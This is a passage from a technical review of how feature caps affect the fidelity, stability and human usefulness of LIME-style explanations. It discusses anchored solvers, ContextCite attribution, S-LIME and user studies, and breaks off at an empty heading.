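If ten of the words raise the output and ten lower it, the omitted effects mostly cancel, leaving little for the shown words' weights to account for. Five words then keep about 24%, nearly the same as with independent features. For text, the accuracy lost to a cap therefore depends on the signs of the omitted weights as well as on how concentrated the weights are.

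### Fidelity differs between inputs to the same model

Hall gives an example in which surrogates for a single model fit very differently. He simulated data with twelve features, eight of which were pure noise. The labels depended on whether X₁X₄ + |X₈|X₉² exceeded a threshold, and about 15% were flipped at random. He then trained a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) and explained three of its predictions with Lasso-based LIME surrogates.

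| Model's prediction | Surrogate's prediction | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

These R² values reflect error from both curvature and omitted features. Curvature probably accounts for a large part of it, since the rule behind the labels consists of products and a square, although Hall had already split the four relevant inputs into ranges to help the surrogates fit non-linear effects. For the prediction of 0.82, a noise feature had the largest contribution. Its bar chart looks as tidy as the others, which is why Hall advises always checking a measure of fit before trusting a LIME explanation. He adds that a poor fit is informative because it often means that the model is strongly non-linear around that input.

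### The 2016 recall test

The original LIME paper tested whether its short explanations were faithful, but it used models that relied on no more features per prediction than the cap allowed, so the cap could not make the explanations less faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to classify product reviews as positive or negative, using one set of 2,000 book reviews and another of 2,000 DVD reviews. They restricted both models to at most ten features for any one review. Because these models are interpretable, the researchers knew exactly which words each prediction used. They then ran LIME with K = 10 and 15,000 altered copies per review, and counted how many of those words it found.

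LIME recovered over 90% of the relevant words on average, for both models and both datasets. A greedy method that removed the most influential words one by one did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. LIME's recovery rate was good evidence that it could find the relevant words among many irrelevant ones when the list had room for all the relevant words.

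This test doesn't show what happens when the list is too short. No model used more than ten words for a review and every explanation could show ten, so a perfect explainer could have listed every word and scored 100%. If the models had used forty words per review, a ten-word list could have recovered at most 25% of them. To measure the loss from the cap, the test would have needed a smaller K or models that used more words.

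Gaudel and colleagues treat recall and R² as separate measures of fidelity, since recall compares lists of features and R² compares outputs. A three-feature explanation of the six-feature example above has a recall of only 50%, yet it keeps 89% of the all-feature R². An explanation could also name every word that a decision tree uses and still predict the tree's output badly, because a weighted sum can't express "this word matters only if that one is absent".

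### Few published curves

The natural way to measure how much local accuracy a cap loses is to explain many of a real model's predictions at K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then plot R² against K with the all-feature fit as the ceiling. Published curves of this kind are hard to find. Gaudel and colleagues plot R² against the kernel width instead.

*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) comes closer to measuring this loss. It compares LIME explanations of image classifiers with different numbers of features, and finds that local fidelity rises with the number of features while one of its other quality scores gets worse. But for images, "number of features" can mean the number of patches an image is cut into. More patches give the surrogate more weights to fit, but they also change the altered copies of the image, so a rise in fidelity doesn't necessarily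 show how much fidelity the surrogate would lose if it could use only some of a fixed set of patches.

Sokol and Flach plot fidelity against complexity for surrogate trees. Under LIME's own loss, a tree whose depth was at most 33% of the number of interpretable features matched LIME's fidelity. A variant adjusted after fitting so that some of its explanations agree with the model exactly needed a depth of up to 55%. A tree can use different features on different branches, so these figures don't apply to a single list of weights.

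Koriche and colleagues' comparison of explainers gives a lower bound on the accuracy lost. On the Nomao dataset, LIME with five weights had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.124 for a dense linear surrogate. The dense surrogate had to match the model at the original input, so an all-feature fit without that constraint would have done at least as well. At least a third of LIME's error on Nomao therefore came from the five-weight limit and the way LIME chose those weights.

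The shortage of curves is odd, because testing another K only requires another regression on copies the model has already scored. The theory explains what determines the loss of local accuracy, but there is still little evidence about how concentrated the weights usually are in the models people explain.

### When leaving features out improves the fit

A cap can only reduce the fidelity of the best possible surrogate on a given neighbourhood. But LIME has to estimate its surrogate from a limited number of perturbed copies of the input, and when there are few copies, a short surrogate can be more accurate than a long one.

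The black-box model normally returns the same output each time it sees the same copy, so there is no measurement noise in the usual sense. But whatever the surrogate can't fit looks like noise in a small sample. Least squares partly fits these accidents, and the more weights it has, the more of them it fits. An approximation derived for normally distributed features gives the size of the effect. If a surrogate with K features has a best possible R² of R²_K, and least squares estimates its weights from n equally weighted copies, then its error on fresh copies is about

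$$\bigl(1-R^2_K\bigr)\times\frac{n-1}{n-K-1}$$

as a share of the variance of the model's output.

Suppose that an input has 200 features, an all-feature R² of 0.80, and six features that hold 90% of the squared weight. The best six-feature surrogate then has an R² of 0.72. The R² on fresh copies depends on how many copies LIME had to learn from:

| Surrogate | 5,000 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|
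| All 200 features | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Six features | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The cap lowers local accuracy by 0.07 with 5,000 copies but raises it by 0.31 with 300. With fewer than 200 copies, least squares has no unique fit using all the features.

The six-feature figures are slightly too favourable because they assume that the right six features are already known. Choosing them from the same 300 copies adds some error, since the wrong features may fit better by chance, but this error grows slowly with the size of the input. For their exact solver, Koriche and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of features.

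This argument for a cap is weak at LIME's default of 5,000 copies for a text. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with that many copies in under three seconds on a laptop. The argument becomes important when each query takes a lot of computation. In the same paper, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes, and thousands of queries per explanation can be impractical with a large language model.

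### ContextCite and fewer queries

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, estimating which parts of the supplied documents led a model to write a particular statement. The features, called sources, are usually sentences. The method deletes random sets of sentences and uses the model to compute the probability p of the original statement given the rest. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear surrogate better because it has no upper or lower bound. A Lasso then fits one weight per sentence.

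In one ContextCite example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. Deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. ContextCite used 32 runs, and its surrogate still closely predicted the model's output on other random deletions. This worked because two sentences accounted for nearly all of the variation in the output, and their effects were additive.

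Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether such concentration is common in a news summarisation task and a question-answering task. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. On the same tasks, they compared the Lasso with ordinary least squares, measuring the error on deletions not used to fit either. The Lasso needed only a few runs to give an accurate surrogate.

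Further experiments tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it consistently matched or beat alternatives based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. More runs could improve it further.

ContextCite deletes each sentence independently with a probability of one half, so the formula for R² at K applies directly. The conditions that let it estimate its surrogate from few runs also let a short list lose little accuracy. The clearest case is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's response. ContextCite gave the injected text the largest weight of any source more than 95% of the time, so a list with one entry would usually have been enough to find it. A summary that draws a little on each of eighty sentences would be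 much harder. The Lasso could still return a short list after 32 runs, but measuring how much it had missed would require a test on fresh deletions.

Like Captum's default, ContextCite uses a fixed Lasso penalty rather than a feature budget. How much sparsity helps the estimate depends on how many queries someone can run, not on how many items a reader can use. A method could fit thirty non-zero weights because that gives the most accurate surrogate, and then display five.

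Later work has kept the approach or looked for savings elsewhere. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reuses ContextCite's procedure to assign weights to individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and likewise notes that the Lasso can learn a useful surrogate from fewer runs than there are sources. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that such surrogates come with no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. Their algorithm instead estimates what would happen if each token alone were deleted, to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of calls that grows as

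$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This expression doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can use fewer calls, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee assumes what they call stability, meaning that the effects of interactions shrink quickly as more tokens take part in them. This replaces the assumption that few tokens matter. They report that measurements on a small language model are consistent with stability. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes backpropagation, which calculates gradients through the network. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals, while LIME and ContextCite do not.

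## What can a short explanation get wrong?

A surrogate can mislead its reader even when its R² is high, because R² averages over thousands of altered copies of the input. The surrogate may give the wrong output for the input it explains. It may list different features when it is run again, or leave out a group of related features that together matter more than any feature on the list.

### The wrong value at the original input

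LIME's surrogate may disagree with the black-box model even at the original input, and a feature cap makes this more likely. In the six-feature example above, the cap left the surrogate's output 0.15 too low at that input, so a reader who adds up the intercept and the bars won't get the model's actual output.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prevent this by combining anchoring with a limit of K non-zero weights. They code each interpretable feature as +1 or −1. In their example, a model sets a bank customer's loan rate at 8%. A two-feature explanation assigns −3 percentage points to her low debts and +11 to her short credit history, which add up to 8.

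Older methods based on Shapley values, which use a formula from game theory to divide a total among contributors, also produce values that always add up to the prediction. But they give every feature a value, and Koriche and colleagues point out that if only the K largest are kept, they no longer add up to the prediction.

### Relevance error and its bound

A surrogate can be anchored and still explain nothing, for example if it has only an intercept set equal to the prediction. Koriche and colleagues therefore judge explanations by their relevance error. For a classifier, this is roughly the chance that the model's prediction changes when the listed features stay fixed and the others vary. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income. A relevance error of 0.02 would mean that the model rejects 2% of the applicants who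 meet both conditions.

The general definition also covers numerical predictions:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2\ \Big|\ w\cdot z=w\cdot x\Bigr]$$

Here w·z is the surrogate's value for the copy z. The average covers only copies whose surrogate value equals the original's. These are usually the copies that keep every listed feature, although changes to two features may sometimes cancel out. Predictions lie between −1 and +1, so the factor of ¼ keeps the error between 0 and 1.

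The neighbourhood is simpler than LIME's. Each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^κ), so a larger κ keeps the copies closer to the original. On average, half the features flip at κ = 0 and about 27% at κ = 1.

Minimising relevance error directly is impractical. Koriche and colleagues prove that doing so for neural networks is NP^PP-hard, a level of difficulty that combines two problems. A solver has to choose the features and, for each choice, count the model's answers over a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the number of features. They instead minimise the fidelity error F, which is a quarter of the surrogate's mean squared error over the whole neighbourhood, and show that it limits the relevance error of any anchored explanation:

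$$R(w)\ \le\ \bigl(1+e^{-\kappa}\bigr)^K\,F(w)$$

The proof uses the copies to which an anchored surrogate gives the same value as the original. That value is f(x), so the surrogate's error on these copies equals the model's departure from f(x), which relevance error measures. These copies are part of the full neighbourhood, so F is at least R times their share of it. That share is at least the chance that all K listed features keep their values, which is (1 + e^−κ)^−K.

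With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at κ = 1 and 1.3 at κ = 3. At κ = 1, any fidelity error above 0.21 gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative. The bound also works in only one direction, because an explanation with a low relevance error may still fit the rest of the neighbourhood badly.

### An exact solver and a fast one

Koriche and colleagues offer two ways to find an anchored list with a low fidelity error. The exact method gives each feature an on/off switch, allows at most K switches to be on, and sets a feature's weight to zero when its switch is off. This is a mixed-integer program because the switches take whole-number values while the weights vary continuously. A commercial solver searches the switch settings and discards groups of them once it proves that they can't contain a better fit. If the solver finishes, its list is the best possible one for those copies.

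The faster method, iterative hard thresholding, works as follows:

1. Start with an intercept equal to the model's prediction and no features.
2. Move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of weights that has at most K non-zero entries and still reproduces the prediction.
4. Repeat the last two steps, 5,000 times in the experiments.

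Simply keeping the K largest weights in the third step would break the anchoring, so the method chooses and adjusts the weights together, which an efficient algorithm can do exactly.

The theoretical guarantee for the faster method is very loose. For K = 5 and κ = 1, it allows a fidelity error about 500 times that of the exact solution, plus an allowance for sampling. In the experiments, however, the two methods' average fidelity errors matched to three decimal places on 12 of 16 datasets, and the faster method was at most 6% worse on the other four.

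The exact solver and thresholding differ mainly in speed. With a two-minute limit, the exact solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 inputs with 149 or more. Thresholding took at most about 0.14 seconds on average, even with 1,652 features, although it ran on a graphics processor and the exact solver did not.

### LIME on 160 predictions

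Koriche and colleagues ran the comparison with LIME on eight classification and eight regression datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and picked ten inputs at random. They explained all 160 predictions with K = 5, κ = 1 and 5,000 copies, and every method used the same copies.

LIME returned five non-zero weights every time, and its surrogate never matched the model's output at the original input. The average gap between the two ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another, on a scale where the two class labels are 2 apart. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was more than 1, which usually means the surrogate's value was closer to the wrong label.

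The table shows average errors on fresh copies for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
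| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver on 14 of the 16 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15. On the other dataset, every method had a relevance error of 0.001. LIME's relevance error was typically about 1.3 times the exact solver's. Someone choosing between the two by average fit would usually have picked LIME and got the feature list that was worse at determining the model's answer.

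LIME's advantage in fidelity grew with its gap at the original input (correlation 0.92). Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME fits the neighbourhood better because nothing forces it to match the prediction at that input. It still fitted worse than the exact solver in 56 of the 160 tasks, presumably because it selects features heuristically.

They also varied K from 1 to 8 on four of the datasets. For both anchored methods, relevance error fell with every added feature, even though the multiplier in the bound grows by 37% each time. LIME's relevance error was higher than the anchored methods' at every K on all four datasets, and on COMPAS it sometimes rose as K increased. At K = 8 it was about four times the exact solver's.

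Using more copies didn't improve LIME either. On the same four datasets, the anchored methods had a lower relevance error with 100 copies than LIME had with 100,000.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The results come from a September 2026 preprint that extends *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025), a conference paper by the same researchers that won a best-paper award and also reported better results than LIME. The researchers chose the criterion, and of the methods tested, only theirs were designed to control it. LIME was not designed to be anchored, and nothing forces a least-squares fit to pass exactly through one chosen point, so 160 failures out of 160 is roughly what we should expect. The size of the gaps is more informative than the number of failures.

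The averages are also noisy because there were only ten inputs per dataset. On Credit Approval, for example, LIME's relevance error averaged 0.043, with a standard deviation of 0.047 across inputs. The consistency of the results across 15 datasets is more convincing than any one row of the table.

Two choices in the setup make the test less like ordinary use. The classifiers returned only a label, −1 or +1, whereas LIME users normally explain a probability, which changes more smoothly. Most of the copies were also impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical column into four ranges, coded each range as a separate feature, and flipped the features independently, so a copy could describe a house with two ages or none. At κ = 1, about 40% of copies put a given column in exactly one range. California Housing has eight numerical columns, so fewer than one copy in a thousand describes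 a house that could exist.

The treatment of the intercept is a more serious uncertainty. In the anchored methods, the intercept counts as one of the K non-zero weights. Koriche and colleagues don't say how they treated LIME's, and it matters in different ways depending on the answer:

- If LIME had five features plus a free intercept, it had six numbers to fit with, against five for the others. That could explain part of its advantage in fidelity.
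- If the intercept took one of LIME's five places, its lists had only four features. That could explain part of its higher relevance error.
- If they left the intercept out when calculating LIME's value at the original input, the reported gaps don't measure LIME's real predictions. This seems unlikely, because leaving it out would normally have ruined LIME's fidelity as well.

Their code is public, so someone could check.

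The definition of relevance error also raises doubt about the paper's explanation that LIME has a higher relevance error because its surrogate isn't anchored to the prediction. The intercept appears on both sides of the condition w·z = w·x, so it cancels. Changing LIME's intercept until the surrogate matched the prediction would anchor it without changing its relevance error, so the lack of anchoring can't be the direct cause. The higher error must come from the features LIME chose and their relative weights, though anchoring may well lead a solver to better features, especially when an intercept takes up a place on the list.

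Users can benefit from knowing the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's at the original input, which they can find by subtracting one from the other. Correcting the intercept would close that gap, but it would worsen the average fit and leave the selected features unchanged.

### Lists that change between runs

LIME draws its perturbed copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can return different lists of features. This is most likely when the last feature on the list and the first one left off are nearly tied.

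On the Lasso path, the next feature to enter is the one whose covariance with the residual is largest in size. LIME has to estimate each covariance by averaging a product over n copies. Suppose that the true gap between two candidates is Δ, and that the difference between their two products has a standard deviation of τ from copy to copy. The estimated gap then has a standard error of τ/√n, and the chance that a run puts the two in the wrong order is about

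$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this chance at a fixed level, n has to grow as τ²/Δ². Half the gap needs four times as many copies, and a tenth of the gap needs a hundred times as many.

*S-LIME* gives an example in which the model's output is exactly x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.70x₃, with independent, normally distributed features. The features should enter in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. With 1,000 copies, about 20% of the paper's runs put x₃ ahead of x₂, close to the 19% the formula predicts. Reducing this to 5% would take about 3,500 copies, or about 90,000 if the weights of x₂ and x₃ were 0.75 and 0.74.

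This model's output has no noise, so the reversals come entirely from chance correlations between features in the random copies. Ranking features by weight would get the order right in every run here, but it also becomes unstable with a real model, which no linear surrogate fits exactly.

Such a swap barely changes R². With a budget of two, the correct list in this example has an R² of 0.76 and the wrong one 0.73. Near-tied features fit the model almost equally well, so LIME has trouble choosing between them. But a doctor who sees temperature on the list in one run and blood pressure in the next would reasonably wonder which one the model uses, even though it uses both.

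### Testing each step of the path

Zhou and colleagues' method adds a statistical test to the Lasso path. Each time a feature is about to enter, it compares the two leading candidates, whose estimated covariances are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and continues only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2\ >\ Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\tau^2}{n}}$$

Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The test checks whether a second run would agree with the first, and the factor of 2 accounts for both runs being equally noisy. If the gap is too small, the method calculates how many copies a gap of that size would need to pass, generates more and starts again. A gap half the required size leads to four times as many copies. The user sets a maximum number of copies, because the method would otherwise run forever when two features have exactly equal effects.

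The researchers measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two five-feature lists with four features in common score 0.67. The researchers first explained a random forest's prediction for one case in a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, running each method 20 times. LIME used 1,000 copies, and their method used up to 10,000.

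| Features listed | LIME | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Longer lists from LIME aren't always less stable. Its choice of a single feature changed, but its lists of two and three features never did. Two features were nearly tied for first place, so the top choice could switch between them, while a list of two included both.

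LIME's lists were much less stable for harder models. One was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 hours). Over 50 patients, the scores for LIME's five-feature lists averaged 0.34, meaning that two runs typically shared about half their features. The tested version scored 0.99 with up to 100,000 copies. For a support-vector machine (another type of classifier) trained on the cancer data, 100,000 copies were not always enough, and the score for five features rose only from 0.18 to 0.67.

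These comparisons gave the new method up to 10 or 100 times as many copies, so they mainly show that more copies make the lists more stable. The test itself adds a way for the user to know when there are enough copies. It checks only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the top candidate with every other candidate, but they used the simpler one because it was more efficient and seemed to work as well.

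Zafar and Khan's DLIME (2019) uses clusters of the training data instead of random copies. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires access to the training data and works poorly if few examples lie near the input. Using more copies doesn't resolve how to divide an image into patches, the choice that mattered most for consistency in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. The exact solver from Koriche and colleagues removes the errors of a heuristic search, but its feature list is the best one only for the copies it was given. They report how its error changes with the number of copies, but not whether repeated runs select the same features.

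Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same list every time, but it doesn't make the list more accurate. In the film review above, K-LASSO would choose "superb" and "funny" over the better pair however many copies it sampled, so extra sampling would only make it choose the worse pair more consistently.

### A group hidden by the cap

Selection methods compare features one at a time, so they can miss a large effect that the model spreads over many small features. Suppose that a credit model adds up the following contributions to the probability that it refuses an applicant:

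| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| High existing debt | 0.20 |
| Short time in current job | 0.18 |
| Low savings | 0.15 |
| Five late payments, each a separate feature | 0.08 each |

With a feature budget of three, the explanation lists debt, employment and savings. It omits the five late payments, which together add 0.40 to the refusal probability, twice as much as the largest listed item. If the model starts from 0.02, the applicant's refusal probability is 0.95. Removing all five late payments would lower it to 0.55, but an applicant who relied on the explanation would expect no change.

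The fidelity score does little to reveal what the explanation leaves out. If the sampler switches each feature on or off independently with equal probability, the three-feature surrogate has an R² of 0.75. If the features were eight words in a long text, the three listed words would act as proxies for the missing five. Before kernel weighting, the listed words' weights would rise to 0.28, 0.26 and 0.23, and R² to 0.89.

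Relevance error does respond to a group like this. When the listed features stay fixed and each of the others disappears with probability p, the average squared change in the output of an additive model is

$$p(1-p)\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j^2+p^2\Bigl(\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\Bigr)^2$$

where S is the list and the sums cover the features left out. When features vary independently, a surrogate with a free intercept loses fidelity only through the first sum. The second sum is large when the omitted features push the same way. At p = 0.27, this average squared change is about 2.6 times as large for five weights of +0.08 as for three of +0.08 and two of −0.08, while R² with independent features is 0.75 in both cases.

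A slightly longer list doesn't solve the problem. A list of four has room for only one of the five tied features, so it shows one late-payment feature at 0.08, and a repeat run may well pick a different one. The full effect of late payments is visible only when the list includes all eight features.

### Grouping and its cost

The obvious remedy is to treat the late payments as one feature. If LIME switches all five on and off together, the combined feature has a weight of 0.40 and ranks first. The budget then counts groups, and a three-item explanation shows late payments, debt and employment. A related technique, the group Lasso, keeps separate weights but penalises each group as a unit, so its members are normally included or excluded together.

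Features in tabular data often fall into natural groups, such as the ranges of a single attribute. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their budget counts each range separately, while people think in terms of whole attributes, so a five-feature explanation could include four different ranges of income. They suggest counting each attribute only once, but leave this to future work because the thresholding method would need a new version of its projection step.

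Texts rarely come with such clear groups. Someone has to decide whether "awful", "boring" and "slow" belong together, and the result depends on that decision. Large groups also have an advantage simply because of their size. A group of fifty unrelated words with weights of 0.01 each would outrank a single word with a weight of 0.40.

Grouping can also hide effects. Two features with weights of +0.20 and −0.20 form a group with a weight of zero, which disappears from the list even though each feature changes the output substantially. When a group does appear, its weight doesn't show whether one late payment accounts for most of the 0.40 or all five contribute equally.

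Two ways of calculating a group's weight can give different results. Adding up the weights from the all-feature fit requires no further model runs, but assumes that the effects add up. Switching the whole group on and off requires running the model on new copies, but can reveal effects that the sum misses. For example, if the credit model refuses anyone with at least one late payment, removing one of the five late payments changes nothing, while removing all of them may reverse the decision. A single weight for the group can represent that rule much more accurately than the sum of five individual weights.

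A less drastic option is to keep the three bars and add two totals for the omitted features, one for positive weights and one for negative. The credit explanation would then show +0.40 and 0 below its three features. Keeping the totals separate prevents opposite effects from cancelling. The totals show that the list omits a large part of the prediction, although not that the missing 0.40 comes from late payments. Calculating them requires a reliable fit on all features, which weight ranking already calculates.

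## Do shorter explanations help people predict what a model will do?

The usual argument for a small feature budget is that people can take in only a limited amount of information. If that limit matters here, someone given a short list of features should predict the black-box model's output more accurately, or at least more quickly, than someone given a long one. Several experiments provide evidence on this, mostly using made-up models whose workings the researchers knew exactly.

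### Seven items, or four

The figure of seven comes from George Miller's 1956 review of experiments on judgement and memory. In the memory experiments, people heard or saw a list of unrelated digits, letters or words once and could usually repeat about seven. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four if people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger units. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues instead asked people with experience of statistics to interpret bar charts in which the effect of one variable depended on others. They did worse with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

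None of these limits gives a value for K, because the explanation stays in view and the reader only has to add its weights. Someone adding ten bars has to remember only the running total, so a longer list mainly takes more time.

It is also unclear what counts as one item. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters but only three items for anyone who recognises the agencies. Five late payments might be one item to a loan officer and five to an applicant. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul and colleagues counted the visual chunks in a chart instead of its features, and calibrated that count against how long people took to read it. Their system mixes curved effects with simple weights, because a curve takes longer to read than a single number.

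Memory limits should matter more when people study explanations and then predict the model's output without them. Some of the experiments below work this way, while others leave the explanation in view.

### Longer rule lists take longer to use

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of explanation length. Participants saw a meal or a medicine that an imaginary system had recommended to an alien, along with the if–then rules behind the recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers used aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. They recruited 600 online workers for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 452 who got enough practice questions right. In the two experiments on length, 161 people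 answered questions with two, six or ten rules.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* describes a 2019 follow-up that recruited 900 people, 367 of whom met the criteria. Its length experiments used two, five or ten rules, and it added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose the recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one observation would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

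The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

| Added complexity | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each input condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

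Going from two rules to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study and 8 to 9 in the second. People also liked the longer lists less. In the first study, their ratings fell by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale over the same range.

New concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and other rules would then refer to "windy". The researchers had expected such labels to help, but people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the full definition stayed inside the rules. The labels in these experiments were arbitrary, and familiar ones may well be easier to use, so this result may not count against grouping features under one name, as in the late-payments example.

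Both papers conclude that length had little effect on accuracy. In the second study, the number of rules made no detectable difference, which supports this conclusion. The first study's results are less clear. The coefficient for each added rule was -0.012 for recipes and -0.017 for medicines, and the medicine result was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If these coefficients are changes in the share of correct answers, going from two rules to ten lowered accuracy by 9 and 14 percentage points, which is not small. The paper reports using logistic regression, which would make both drops less than four points. However, a logistic regression on so few answers couldn't have produced such low p-values from such small coefficients, so the larger drops seem more likely.

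The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people may have dealt with longer lists by taking more time. The type of task mattered more than the length of the list. In the 2019 length experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 76% to 82% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions.

These results don't transfer directly to LIME, because people use rules differently from weights. A reader given ten rules can look for the one that applies and skip the rest, but predicting the output from ten weights requires combining them all. Length might therefore be a bigger problem for linear explanations. The experiments also didn't test fidelity, since the rules completely described the imaginary system at every length.

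### Two weights or four

If people cope with longer explanations by taking more time, a shorter one should help most when time is limited. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this with feature weights in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. Participants diagnosed aliens as healthy or sick from measurements such as core temperature and glow. As the explanation, an "alien researcher" provided a weight for each measurement. Each participant first studied ten aliens with the correct diagnoses, then diagnosed 30 more with the weights still on the screen. Some groups also had a countdown, and the suggested time on a sample screen was 13 seconds per alien.

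The sample screen shows how the weights work. The alien has a core temperature of 90 out of 100, a glow of 40, an antenna length of 20 and a hearing score of 100. The weights are −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. Treating the measurements as fractions of 100, the weighted sum is

$$0.9(-0.13)+0.4(-1)+0.2(0.6)+1(0.5)\approx 0.10$$

A positive sum means the alien is healthy. A short explanation might keep only the weights of −1 for glow and 0.5 for hearing, which give −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.10 and the same diagnosis. It can also make the task much simpler, because the participant only has to check whether glow is below 50. Hearing was apparently fixed at 100 to provide this cut-off, since the underlying rule uses only the other three measurements.

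Before recruiting people, the researchers ran the experiment on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples. One version could use the full weighted sum and did equally well with short and long explanations. The other, which represented people with little time or attention, could use only the two largest weights and did better with the short explanation. That result was almost guaranteed, because a user who reads only two weights misses nothing when there are only two, so the experiment with people was the more important test.

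Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people across all their tasks, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. Those 156 were spread over 16 groups of 7 to 13 people, with a median of ten. The "faithful" explanation had about four weights here, and the "sparse" one had two. Two other kinds of explanation kept the same weights for every alien.

The paper reports that participants under time pressure did worse with the faithful explanation than with the sparse one (p < 0.01), and that the two worked about equally well without time pressure, though neither finding is very secure.

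The paper doesn't specify which participants the p-value covers. It appears to come from a second analysis of only the better-scoring half of each group, because the results for all participants show no significant difference between the two explanations under time pressure. Including only the top half leaves about five people per group and makes the comparison harder to interpret. If six of ten people learned to use one explanation but only three of ten learned to use the other, the top half of the first group would all have learned, while the top half of the second would include two people who were guessing. The gap between the two halves would then partly reflect how many people learned the task, not just how well they did after learning it.

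The finding of no difference without time pressure is also weak because two groups of ten could easily miss a useful advantage for either explanation. In the timed version, scores clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing. If untimed scores were as spread out, with half of each group in each cluster, the groups' averages would have to differ by nearly nine answers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

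Many participants never learned to use the weights. Across the groups that made diagnoses, which probably had about 80 people in total, 15 said they multiplied each weight by its measurement and added up the results. Another four described the shortcut of checking whether a measurement with a negative weight was above 50. Others invented rules from the ten examples or based their answers on the highest or lowest measurement.

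The biggest problem in applying this experiment to LIME is that shortening the explanation didn't remove any useful information. For any one alien, the diagnosis depended on whether a single measurement was above 50, so two weights were enough to describe it. The researchers created the longer explanation by adding or subtracting 0.6 from weights that should have been zero, which made it, if anything, slightly less accurate than the short one. In a real explanation, the seventh feature usually has some effect on the model's output, so leaving it out lowers fidelity. Because the experiment compared explanations of different lengths at almost the same fidelity, it can't show whether a shorter list is worth a loss of fidelity.

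The researchers suggest that time pressure could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether length affects people's predictions. In one of those studies, people could simulate an apartment-price model with two features but not one with eight. The time-pressure explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the top-scoring halves of a few small groups.

### When a small weight is the answer

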